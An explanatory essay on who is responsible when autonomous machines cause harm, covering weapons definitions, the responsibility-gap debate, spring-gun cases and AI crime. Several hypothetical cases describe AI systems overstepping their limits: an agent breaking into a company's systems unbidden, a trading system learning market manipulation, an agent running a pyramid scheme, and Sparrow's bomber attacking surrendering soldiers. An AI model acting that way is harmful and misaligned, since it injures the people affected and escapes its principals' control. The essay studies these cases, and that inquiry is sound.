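# Machines that act without a human trigger, and who is responsible for the harm they cause

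## What it means for a machine to act without a human trigger

Some machines cause harm that no person ordered. A weapon picks its own target, a radiotherapy machine delivers an overdose, or a driverless car hits a pedestrian. An AI agent breaks into a company's systems when nobody told it to access them. An AI agent is software that carries out a task by operating other software, often over many steps without anyone approving each one. Philosophers, lawyers and armed forces have argued for more than two decades about who should be held responsible for such harm. They disagree partly because they have different machines in mind, and partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

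*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a philosophical book chapter, recounts a much-discussed case from Libya. A United Nations panel of experts described an attack drone called the Kargu-2, which may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. It remains uncertain whether any drone did this. If one did, somebody carried it to the front, switched it on and launched it, but nobody chose which particular soldiers it would attack.

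Launching a drone and deciding on its attack are separate acts, and much of the argument depends on this distinction. Activation is the earlier human act of switching on, arming or deploying a machine. A human trigger is a human decision that directly sets off the particular act that causes harm. An autonomous action is one that a machine takes after activation, in response to its surroundings or its own processing, without a human trigger in between. Nearly every machine that causes harm was activated by a person, but the harmful act itself may have had no human trigger.

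In an ordinary drone strike in Ukraine, three to six people are behind a single small attack drone, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides to strike. If the drone has no radio link and finds its own target, all of these people may still have played some part before launch, but the commander's decision then applies to whatever the drone finds.

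### Where the definitions draw the line

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches such a weapon, it triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

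The American definition is shorter. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so long as they can attack without further input. The original 2012 wording, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time, ended with "a human operator". Dropping "human" doesn't seem to change the meaning, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

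A new version is due. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. President Trump then ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

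Both definitions assume that the weapon has been activated and define autonomy by what happens afterwards. The American directive classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself after launch and nobody can call it back, because an operator has already selected the target. The target may be a group, but it must be a particular one, such as a specific formation of tanks rather than any tanks of a certain model. The test is therefore whether a person chose the specific target or only approved a description that it turned out to fit.

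Officials do not always describe the policy this way. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who maintains that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. "In the loop" normally means that a human approves each action, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of weapons that need no further input. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify when they exercise it. The official adds that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That may be right, but the argument for it cannot depend on a human trigger, because the definition does not require one.

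The definitions also leave a good deal out. The Department of Defense exempts mines, unarmed platforms and "cyberspace capabilities" from its directive, so the directive wouldn't cover an AI agent that broke into a network unbidden, even if the military had built it. Bondar and Mande want the department to widen its definition to include the software that assigns targets to drones. They argue that the lethal decision increasingly happens in that software rather than in the drone. There is no agreed international definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) complains that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments at the UN in November agreed to more talks without a firm commitment.

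Activation can authorize a narrow or a very wide range of attacks. Under American policy, a weapon should finish its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get more human input. An officer who sends a munition after radar transmitters in one empty valley for ten minutes has decided nearly everything about the attack. An officer who sends the same munition over a city for a week leaves nearly all of that undecided. Neither has pulled a trigger in the strict sense, but it would be odd to treat their positions as the same.

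### Waiting devices, malfunctions and machines that choose

Machines can act without a human trigger for quite different reasons, and the gap between the last human decision and the harm differs with each.

A landmine responds to one fixed signal, pressure above a set level, and always in the same way. The soldier who buries it may be dead by the time it goes off many years later, but that soldier settled in advance exactly what it would do, leaving open only who would step on it and when. Under the plain wording of the ICRC's definition, a mine looks like a crude autonomous weapon with body weight as its target profile, whereas the United States excludes mines by name. The disagreement has more to do with the fact that mines already have their own body of law, and that few people think of them as deciding anything, than with how they work.

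In a malfunction, the machine departs from what its makers designed it to do. The last human decision may come only seconds before the harm, as when a radiographer presses the button for a prescribed dose and the machine delivers a far larger one. Pressing the button is a human trigger of a kind, but for the prescribed treatment, not for the overdose, which nobody chose. The human decisions that bear on the overdose itself came earlier, from whoever wrote the software, tested it, or failed to pass on a previous complaint.

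Other systems are designed to choose. A driverless car decides when to brake, and a hunting munition selects a target. "Choose" here means only that the machine's own processing determines which of many possible acts it performs, and doesn't imply a mind. Such a machine can do harm while working as its makers intended. The last human decision was to delegate a range of decisions to the machine, and the harmful act fell within that range. The system doesn't need a physical body either. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose software assigns small jobs to workers, checks the results and handles the pay. When a system only produces words for a person to read, a further complication is that the reader then chooses what to do.

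Learning makes a machine's actions harder to predict from its design. The same chapter describes AIBO, Sony's 1999 robot dog, which adapts its walk to the layout of its owner's house. After a few weeks, its gait depends on that layout as well as on Sony's design. This hardly matters with a toy, but the designers of a car or weapon that learns may be unable to predict what it will do in a given situation, even though they know how they built it.

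The line between malfunctioning and choosing badly can be hard to draw. If a car's software takes a pedestrian for a shadow, the car has arguably departed from its design, because its engineers wanted it to recognise pedestrians. But they trained it to do so in most cases, and they knew that it would sometimes miss. The Department of Defense avoids the problem by defining "failure" very broadly, to include coding errors, malfunctions, enemy decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". This definition is sensible for planning a test programme but too coarse for assigning blame, because it treats an engineer who left a known bug in place the same as one whose well-designed system met a situation that nobody had imagined.

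### Kinds of responsibility

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses a story about a laboratory to separate three senses of "responsible". A scientist is carrying a glass tube of toxin when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She and the fly are both causally responsible, because they were part of the chain of events that led to the deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means other people may fairly blame or punish her. In both versions she has role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with her job, such as checking the tube for cracks.

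The law also distinguishes civil liability, criminal liability and state responsibility. Civil liability is a duty to compensate. In a negligence claim, the injured person must normally prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so a manufacturer may have to pay for damage from a defective product even if it took care in making it. Criminal liability exposes a person or company to punishment, and for serious offences prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. Under the international law of state responsibility, a country answers to other countries when it breaches its international obligations, and the conduct of its armed forces counts as its own.

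In a harmful accident, the person who launched the machine, the person who acted carelessly and the company that supplied the faulty part can all be different, as a hypothetical case shows. An army on a peacetime exercise launches a munition that searches for radar signals inside a marked area of sea. The munition drifts out of the area, homes in on the radar of a foreign fishing boat and kills a crew member. The operator had followed every instruction. A test manager at the manufacturer had twice watched the munition stray during trials and approved it anyway. The drift came from a faulty positioning chip, whose supplier had run all the checks anyone could reasonably ask for.

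Who is responsible for the death depends on the kind of responsibility meant. Everyone on that list is causally responsible, and so is the munition. The moral blame falls mainly on the test manager. A negligence claim would go to the manufacturer, because employers are generally liable for their staff's carelessness. In a country that makes producers of defective parts strictly liable, the chip supplier may also owe damages, even though it was not at fault. The test manager is the only plausible criminal defendant, and a court might well acquit if the prosecution could not show recklessness. The country whose army launched the munition would probably owe reparation to the fishing boat's country, even though none of the soldiers did anything wrong. Legal immunities for armed forces and their contractors could block some of these claims.

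Sometimes the person to blame for a harm is hard to find, as when someone steps in chewing gum that a stranger dropped an hour ago. In other cases, so many people contributed that it is hard to sort out their shares of the blame. The chapter seems right to argue that the real puzzle about autonomous machines is different from both of these. It is whether there are cases in which a full investigation that established every fact would find nobody whom it was fair to blame.

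### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame set two conditions, which go back at least to Aristotle, who excused what people do under outside force or in ignorance. The first is control, which means that what happened must have depended, in the right way, on the person's own choices. A scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye has no control over the stumble. The second is knowledge, which means that the person must have known, or at least ought to have known, what they were doing and what might come of it. Someone who didn't bother to read a warning label is therefore not excused by their ignorance of what it said.

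A person can meet both conditions, control and knowledge, before the moment of harm. A driver who has fallen asleep has neither when the car leaves the road, but people blame the driver for carrying on while tired. Philosophers call this tracing. For a machine that acts without a human trigger, the obvious earlier point to consider is when someone activated it, and before that, when it was designed and tested. Much of the dispute is about whether people had enough control and knowledge at those points to be responsible for the later harm.

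The American definition of an autonomous weapon in effect describes a loss of control, since the operator need do nothing further. The ICRC's definition adds a loss of knowledge, since the user does not know whom the weapon will strike. Both losses are partial. The Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. An officer who fields such a weapon therefore knows that it may sometimes hit the wrong thing, but not when or whom. Whether that is enough for blame is unclear, because people judge comparable cases differently. Hardly anyone says that a minister who approves a motorway is killing people, though the minister knows that some will die on it, but everyone says so of a man who fires into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit.

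The term "control" is also ambiguous. The White House's June memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That may be enough control over a slow machine, but when a munition strikes within seconds of finding a target, people may be able to correct it only after it has hit its first victim.

The main positions differ over what to do when people have little control over a machine and little knowledge of what it will do. Philosophers such as Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow hold that some machine-caused harm leaves a responsibility gap, in which it seems somebody should be to blame but nobody can fairly be blamed. Their opponents hold that the people who built, deployed or supervised the machine always remain answerable, because they chose to let it act. In the debate on weapons, some argue that people must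 keep enough control over the use of force for someone to be answerable for it. Others argue that someone should compensate the victim even if nobody was at fault. The most radical proposal is to hold the machine itself liable.

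## The view that some machine-caused harm is nobody's fault

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, when he was thinking more about elevators and toy dogs than weapons. In *The responsibility gap*, he writes that people normally divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The operating manual sets out what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine does something outside the manual, responsibility passes back to the manufacturer. Similarly, someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody's understanding of how to use a candle includes explosions.

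Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down once machines learn. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. People control a machine only to the extent that they can predict what it will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do in a given situation.
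4. So neither has enough control to be fairly responsible for what it does.
5. Society cannot, or will not, do without such machines.
6. So there will be harm for which nobody is fairly responsible.

Most of the paper defends the claim about prediction. In conventional software, the programmer writes every instruction and anyone can check them, so an error is always the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can find out what it does only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while in use, so it keeps changing after it is tested. An elevator controller in a ninety-floor tower has to learn to send idle cars to the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and to unlearn this afterwards. It learns by trying things that may not work, so some errors are part of how it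 operates rather than defects that somebody left in. Matthias adds genetic programming, in which software evolves further software, and agents that act out of their maker's sight, so that the maker may learn of a fault too late to intervene.

If the elevator strands an executive for half an hour and he misses a meeting at great cost, the manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer is not responsible for it. He makes the same point with a Mars rover. If a technician steering it from Earth loses it down a hole, in a sandstorm and with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss. In a second version, the rover's software learns from its own camera which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and the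 rover drives into a hole by itself. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it had gathered on Mars, which were never part of the program.

Later writers put less emphasis on learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a system can be too opaque or complicated to predict even if it has stopped learning or never learned.

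### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their surrender. It does this for reasons of its own, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when the machine does it.

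He rules out the programmers, unless they were negligent, for two reasons. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns and decides for itself will, by design, sometimes make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

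Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow agrees for ordinary weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for any resulting deaths. The same rule would apply to autonomous weapons if they were merely erratic. But their supporters promote them as more accurate than ordinary bombs, so Sparrow thinks their autonomy must amount to more than unpredictability. The weapons choose targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. The more the choice is the machine's own, the greater the risk of punishing officers for decisions they did not control. Sparrow argues that beyond some point it is no longer fair to hold them responsible.

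That leaves the machine. In Sparrow's view, people can hold something responsible only if they can punish it, and they can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that would make them feel they had wronged it if it later proved innocent. No existing or planned weapon comes close to meeting that condition. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, a reply to Sparrow in The Gradient, calls his whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

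Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, and that this is the least that armies owe their enemies. Matthias does not draw the same conclusion about learning machines in general, because he thinks traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration cannot do without them.

Matthias's argument requires only that people cannot predict the machine, while Sparrow's requires that the machine choose in some stronger sense, which he admits he cannot define exactly. He also grants that the weapons of 2007 were still much like other long-range weapons. Oimann (2023) reviews the debate in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* and finds that writers who compare autonomous weapons with soldiers tend to see a gap, while those who compare them with conventional weapons see only delayed human decisions.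 A munition like the Kargu-2, which classifies what its camera picks up and attacks accordingly, seems closer to an artillery shell than to Sparrow's bomber. If so, Sparrow's reasoning leaves the commander responsible for what the munition does.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Much machine-caused harm supports neither argument. Oimann separates easy cases from hard ones. An engineer who programs a weapon to attack civilians, or an operator who sends it on an unlawful attack, has used the machine as a tool and is to blame in the ordinary way. A careless person is also to blame, because they could have prevented the harm by doing what they ought to have done anyway. In a hard case, someone is harmed although nobody acted carelessly or with bad intent. The munition that hit the fishing boat is an easy case because of the test manager who approved it. It would be a hard case if the faulty chip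 were the only explanation for the death.

Even in a hard case, the harm may simply be an accident. Oimann reports that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue this by comparing autonomous weapons with bridges. Engineers design a bridge to withstand conditions up to a certain level. If it collapses under less than that, someone is responsible, perhaps the engineer or an inspector. If it collapses in a once-a-century storm that the designers reasonably decided not to build for, the deaths are tragic but nobody need be to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody yet knows how to set such a level for a machine whose behaviour emerges in use, and that leaving it to engineers would let them judge their own work. They note that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors to decide what counts as medical negligence.

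The comparison with bridges works well for the stranded executive and the lost rover, but less well for the soldiers who were trying to surrender. A bridge does not pick its victims, whereas Sparrow's bomber does something that would be a crime if a person did it, which is why it seems that somebody ought to answer for it. People who believe in a responsibility gap take that impression seriously, while their critics think it is a habit left over from cases in which a person was at the controls.

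### Many hands

The difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors, which political theorists call the problem of many hands, is often confused with the responsibility gap. For a driverless car, for example, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list a driver, a car manufacturer, one company that supplies the digital systems and another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose trips provided data, and separate agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. Any of them might contribute to a crash and have a decent excuse.

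Oimann argues that the problem of many hands is different from a responsibility gap, because when many people contribute to a harm, the group is still responsible, even if its responsibility cannot be divided among its members. A real gap could arise with one inventor and one machine. This distinction seems right if groups can be morally responsible, which philosophers dispute.

In practice, the two problems tend to occur together. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that when many AI agents interact, the chain of responsibility may have no single end, and there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human. But the lack of a traceable connection does not prove that nobody was at fault. If a company connects its agents in a way that makes their decisions impossible to trace, it is responsible for that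 choice, which may have been careless.

### Wanting someone to blame

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) distinguishes two gaps that earlier writers had mostly treated together. A compensation gap arises when someone is injured and nobody owes damages. Legislatures can close it by making companies strictly liable or setting up an insurance fund. A retribution gap arises when people want to see a culpable wrongdoer punished and there isn't one. Danaher considers this gap much harder to close, since a statute cannot make anyone deserve punishment.

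Danaher argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to blame. People readily see events as somebody's doing, all human societies punish, and in experiments people will punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to fit the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was, not to what would deter others. But the robots lack the necessary moral capacities, and their makers will lack the necessary guilt, which for Danaher means intention, recklessness or gross negligence. His gap is therefore wider than Matthias's, since a programmer who was slightly careless is at fault, and may owe damages, but does not deserve the punishment that people want.

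Danaher predicts that people will demand punishment where moral theory does not allow it. This demand is not evidence that anyone deserves punishment, and Danaher does not claim that it is. One likely result is scapegoating. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, warns that liability may fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. Matthias had a similar worry, and wanted morality and the law to deal with the gap openly so that people would not be blamed for things they could not control.

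Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. The culpability gap is the one that Matthias and Sparrow describe. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on diagnostic software and cannot tell the patient why it found a disease. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot give citizens the explanations they owe them. For example, some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes. An active responsibility gap opens when people who build or use AI do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or know it but lack the training or motivation to do it. A manager may believe that users' privacy is someone else's business, or soldiers may know the law but give in to pressure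 from their superiors.

Only the culpability gap involves harm that is nobody's fault. Someone can agree that opaque software makes it harder for doctors and officials to explain their decisions, and still think that a person is always to blame when the software does damage. The active responsibility gap may even count against Matthias's view, because a manager who never considered what a product might do to people can plausibly be blamed.

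### Crimes with no guilty human

The view is most persuasive in criminal law, because serious offences usually require a guilty mind. *‘Hard AI Crime’* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) defines its title term as an act by an AI that would be a crime if a person did it, but for which no human is criminally responsible. The AI must have chosen its own means to a goal that people set, with no human taking part in its decisions. The people behind it must neither have intended the crime nor been reasonably able to foresee it. Where the offence requires a particular purpose, the AI itself must have acted for that purpose.

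Nerantzi and Sartor take their example from the financial markets. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. Investigators followed a digital trail to Navinder Sarao in Britain, whose software had been spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. His was an easy case because the software did what he had set it up to do. The case is harder if a firm tells a learning system to maximise profit and the system learns to spoof by itself. The European Union's rules on market abuse require intent for the crime, and nobody at the firm intended any spoofing. Hacking offences that require intent raise a similar difficulty. Nerantzi and Sartor do not regard this as a failure of criminal law. In their view, an event for which nobody is culpable may be a tragedy or a matter for compensation, but it isn't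 a crime. They propose deterring the AI instead of looking for a human to punish.

Nerantzi and Sartor weaken their own example by remarking that the trading system would only be learning what every human trader knows from the start, that the best way to make money is not always lawful. If every trader knows this, the firm could surely have foreseen the manipulation, and telling a machine to maximise profit without forbidding manipulation looks careless. The firm escapes conviction only because this offence requires more than carelessness. Their later chapter, *Crimes without criminals* (2025), defines hard AI crimes more strictly, as acts that no human planned or was even able to foresee, and it is doubtful that the trading example qualifies. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law likens AI agents to children, who can act intentionally without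 being culpable, but would allow punishment of people who delegate to them carelessly or fail to build in a mechanism that keeps them within the law.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents that hire people. A website called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise errands. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man named David at the door of Soho House in Barcelona. Some users call the site a scam, but it shows that the arrangement is technically possible. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs a pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to set up a company and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, to the user's shock. Neither the user nor the developer had criminal intent, and legally the agent cannot have any.

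If the freelancers don't know what they are part of, the law treats them as innocent agents. Krook illustrates this with the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple, she handed it to their child, and the child died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but the wife was innocent because she didn't know about the poison. She had a murderer behind her, whereas Krook's freelancers have only software and a user who wanted to get rich.

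Krook concludes that nobody is liable for the pyramid scheme if the freelancers knew nothing. This seems right for offences that require intent. Krook's reason for clearing the developers, that they did not foresee the agent's misbehaviour, is less convincing, because Krook also collects reports of agents doing damaging things that nobody had asked for. *Operational Agency* argues more generally that when an AI makes its own decisions, the people behind it are too far removed from the act to have the mental state the law requires. That is plausible for intent, but recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, which people can do even when the AI makes its own decisions.

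### Foreseeing the kind of harm but not the act

Responsibility depends largely on what people have to foresee, and this is the weakest part of Matthias's argument. He requires them to predict what the machine will do in a particular situation. But the maker of a learning elevator knows it will sometimes keep people waiting, and a general who fields an autonomous weapon knows it will sometimes hit the wrong people. People ordinarily blame one another on the basis of this kind of general knowledge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a well-trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable when it kills innocent civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behavior well enough. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less power over such decisions.

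The law of negligence supports a similar answer. Danaher, drawing on the law professor Ryan Calo, points out that many legal tests ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and argues that they cannot be stretched to cover advanced robots. That seems too strong. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while a boy was playing there, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords found for the boy because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

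In criminal law, Krook suggests that someone who sets an AI to commit one crime will generally be liable if it commits a larger crime of the same kind that they foresaw as possible. But the older cases behind this rule have lost much of their force since *R v Jogee* (2016), in which the UK Supreme Court decided that foresight is only evidence of intent, not a substitute for it.

Matthias anticipated the objection in a footnote. He writes that someone may know that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, but that this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This is a poor answer, because by the same reasoning nobody could blame a drunk driver for a crash if the driver knew only that some such journeys end badly. Matthias does allow that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning, but he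 calls this "a different point".

Nerantzi and Sartor have a better reply. They accept that people often cannot rule out in advance that an AI agent will do something harmful, but deny that this abstract possibility makes them guilty. Punishing people for it would resemble strict liability, which they think belongs in civil law. The strength of this reply depends on how specific the warning was. Any employee or dog may do something harmful, but the risk that a trading system will manipulate the market if its only goal is profit is much more specific, and a firm can do something about it.

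Another defence starts from Oimann's point that those who believe in gaps have a narrow kind of responsibility in mind, that of particular users for a particular bad outcome. Showing that an engineer designed a weapon badly does not yet show that anyone is responsible, in this sense, for the killing. The point has some merit, since a commander who recklessly deployed Sparrow's bomber has done wrong, but hardly in the way that a pilot who decided to bomb the surrendering soldiers would have. However, this defence changes the claim, because it makes the harm somebody's fault after all, even if the fault is smaller than the victims might expect or of a different kind.

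The remaining cases involve harm that people foresaw and had good reason to risk. Matthias describes a system that learns to find lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, knowing that some healthy people would therefore be wrongly diagnosed. He thinks that nobody can fairly blame the programmer for these false alarms if the machine's limitations were clear beforehand. He seems to be right, but for a different reason from the one he gives. The designers predicted the errors, and they are blameless because missed cancers would have been worse and the alternative in those places was often no diagnosis at all. Surgeons routinely take risks on the same grounds, using instruments that behave predictably.

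## The view that the people behind the machine are always answerable

Long before anyone built a machine that could learn, absent landowners used spring guns to shoot people. A spring gun is a firearm with a wire tied to its trigger, so that it shoots whoever walks into the wire or opens a door. Nobody fires the gun by hand, but English and American courts have held the person who set it responsible for the injury.

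### Spring guns

The Court of Common Pleas decided the English case, *Bird v Holbrook*, in May 1828. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took more than £20 worth of flowers and roots, he installed a spring gun and ran its wires across several paths, about fifteen inches off the ground. He put up no notice, because he wanted to catch the thief. Bird, who was nineteen, went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee.

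Bird won. Mr Justice Burrough pointed out that even if Holbrook had been there, he could not lawfully have detained a mere trespasser, and "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Eight years earlier, in *Ilott v Wilkes*, English judges had ruled against a trespasser who knew about the guns. In a passage that an American court quoted in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), Mr Justice Holroyd reasoned that firing the gun was then the trespasser's own act, not that of the man who set it. So at common law, liability depended a good deal on whether the victim had been warned. Parliament banned most spring guns in 1827, after Bird was injured. According to the North Herts Museum's *man traps and spring guns at burymead*, the ban exempted only devices set inside a home between sunset and sunrise.

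The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971) is the better-known case. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. They boarded up the windows and posted "no trespass" signs, and in June 1967 they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower right leg. He spent 40 days in hospital. He pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine.

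A local jury awarded Katko $20,000 in compensation and a further $10,000 to punish the Brineys, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict. An owner in the bedroom would have had no right to shoot a man for taking fruit jars, so he had no right to set a gun to do it. According to the legal treatise on which the judges relied, a warning sign would not have changed this. They also quoted the US Supreme Court's view that such an injury is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it". One judge, Larson, dissented. The Brineys had testified that they meant only to frighten intruders, and he thought the jury should have decided whether this was true. If it was, he would have held them liable only for negligence.

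The owner's absence did not help him in either case, and it arguably made his conduct worse. Anyone standing in Holbrook's garden would have seen a young man looking for a bird. Holbrook relied on a wire that would set off the gun whether or not the person who touched it was a thief, and so gave up his chance to hold fire.

The comparison with modern machines holds only up to a point. A spring gun does one thing, and the person who sets it knows what that is but not who will be hit. Among the American criminal cases that the Iowa judges listed, one gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop, and another killed a boy at a chili stand. Hansard, the parliamentary record, reports that Tennyson, who sponsored the English ban, spoke of "a multitude of dreadful accidents" when the House of Commons debated it in March 1827. The cases therefore bear directly on landmines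 and on munitions that attack whatever fits a target profile.

An AI agent that breaks into a company is different, because its developer did not aim it at anybody and may not have known that it would break into anything. Meyerowitz (2019), in the law journal column *Landmarks*, reconsiders *Katko* in light of security robots. A robot ordered to shoot burglars would be equivalent to the Brineys' shotgun. If a robot ordered to patrol a warehouse injures someone in a way nobody had planned, Larson's dissent is the better guide, because he asked what the owners intended and how careful they had been. The spring-gun cases establish that the lack of a human trigger is no excuse by itself, but not that somebody is answerable for a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict.

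### Responsibility as a social arrangement

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2014) objects that Matthias and Sparrow write as if unpredictable machines would by themselves produce a responsibility gap. In her view, deciding to build and release machines that nobody can understand or control does not commit people to accepting that nobody will answer for what those machines do. Accepting that is a separate decision, and a gap can arise only if people make both.

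Johnson's reasoning depends on treating responsibility as accountability, which she takes, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, to be a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum, which may be a court, a client or the public, can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. People create these relationships through laws, job descriptions, professional codes and user manuals. Engineers answer for their bridges partly because their profession has long told the public that they do. People can set the terms of accountability for learning machines too, and Johnson sees good reason to keep humans accountable, since this keeps pressure on developers to make their products safe.

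The history of the elevator, Matthias's own example, gives her some support. *AI and Moral Responsibility* recalls that when automatic elevators replaced those with human operators, responsibility for accidents moved to the manufacturer if the design was bad, to the building's owner if the maintenance was bad, and to passengers if they misused the elevator. Nobody claimed that this left a gap in responsibility. But the essay goes too far in concluding that there can be no gap as long as the machine isn't a moral agent, because Sparrow finds a gap in exactly that case. The early automatic elevators also followed fixed instructions, whereas the elevators that worried Matthias learn.

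When Johnson wrote, it was still unclear whether regulators would ever accept driverless cars. She cited a Pentagon report as a sign that military robots might be developed to support human decisions instead of replacing them. Developers have since released AI agents whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, so people have in effect decided to use such machines. Whether anyone has to answer for these machines is still open, as she said it would be.

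An obvious objection is that a society can arrange to hold anybody responsible, even a scapegoat. Matthias accepted this and asked whether it would be fair. Johnson's paper cites earlier work by Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, who observe that people already have to answer for outcomes they could not control, for instance under strict liability. Such rules, however, settle only who pays compensation. Johnson makes a good case that society can always have someone who must explain the harm and put things right, but she offers much less on whether it is fair to blame that person.

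### What would be bad about a gap?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to foresee or reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, although she could neither control nor predict what it did.

Königs therefore confines gaps to what Oimann calls hard cases, where nobody was careless or malicious. Those who think autonomy creates gaps must either insist that it excuses even careless people, which hardly anyone believes, or describe conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the damage but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. It is hard to think of an example. The careful makers of Matthias's cancer detector are blameless, but so are the careful makers of a conventional X-ray machine that misses a tumour.

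Königs does not deny that responsibility gaps may exist. His second challenge is to explain why they would matter. One common worry is that developers and commanders who cannot be blamed will stop taking care. Königs replies that any gap excuses only those who did take care. Careless people can still face blame, compensation claims and punishment, so they have the same reasons to be careful as before.

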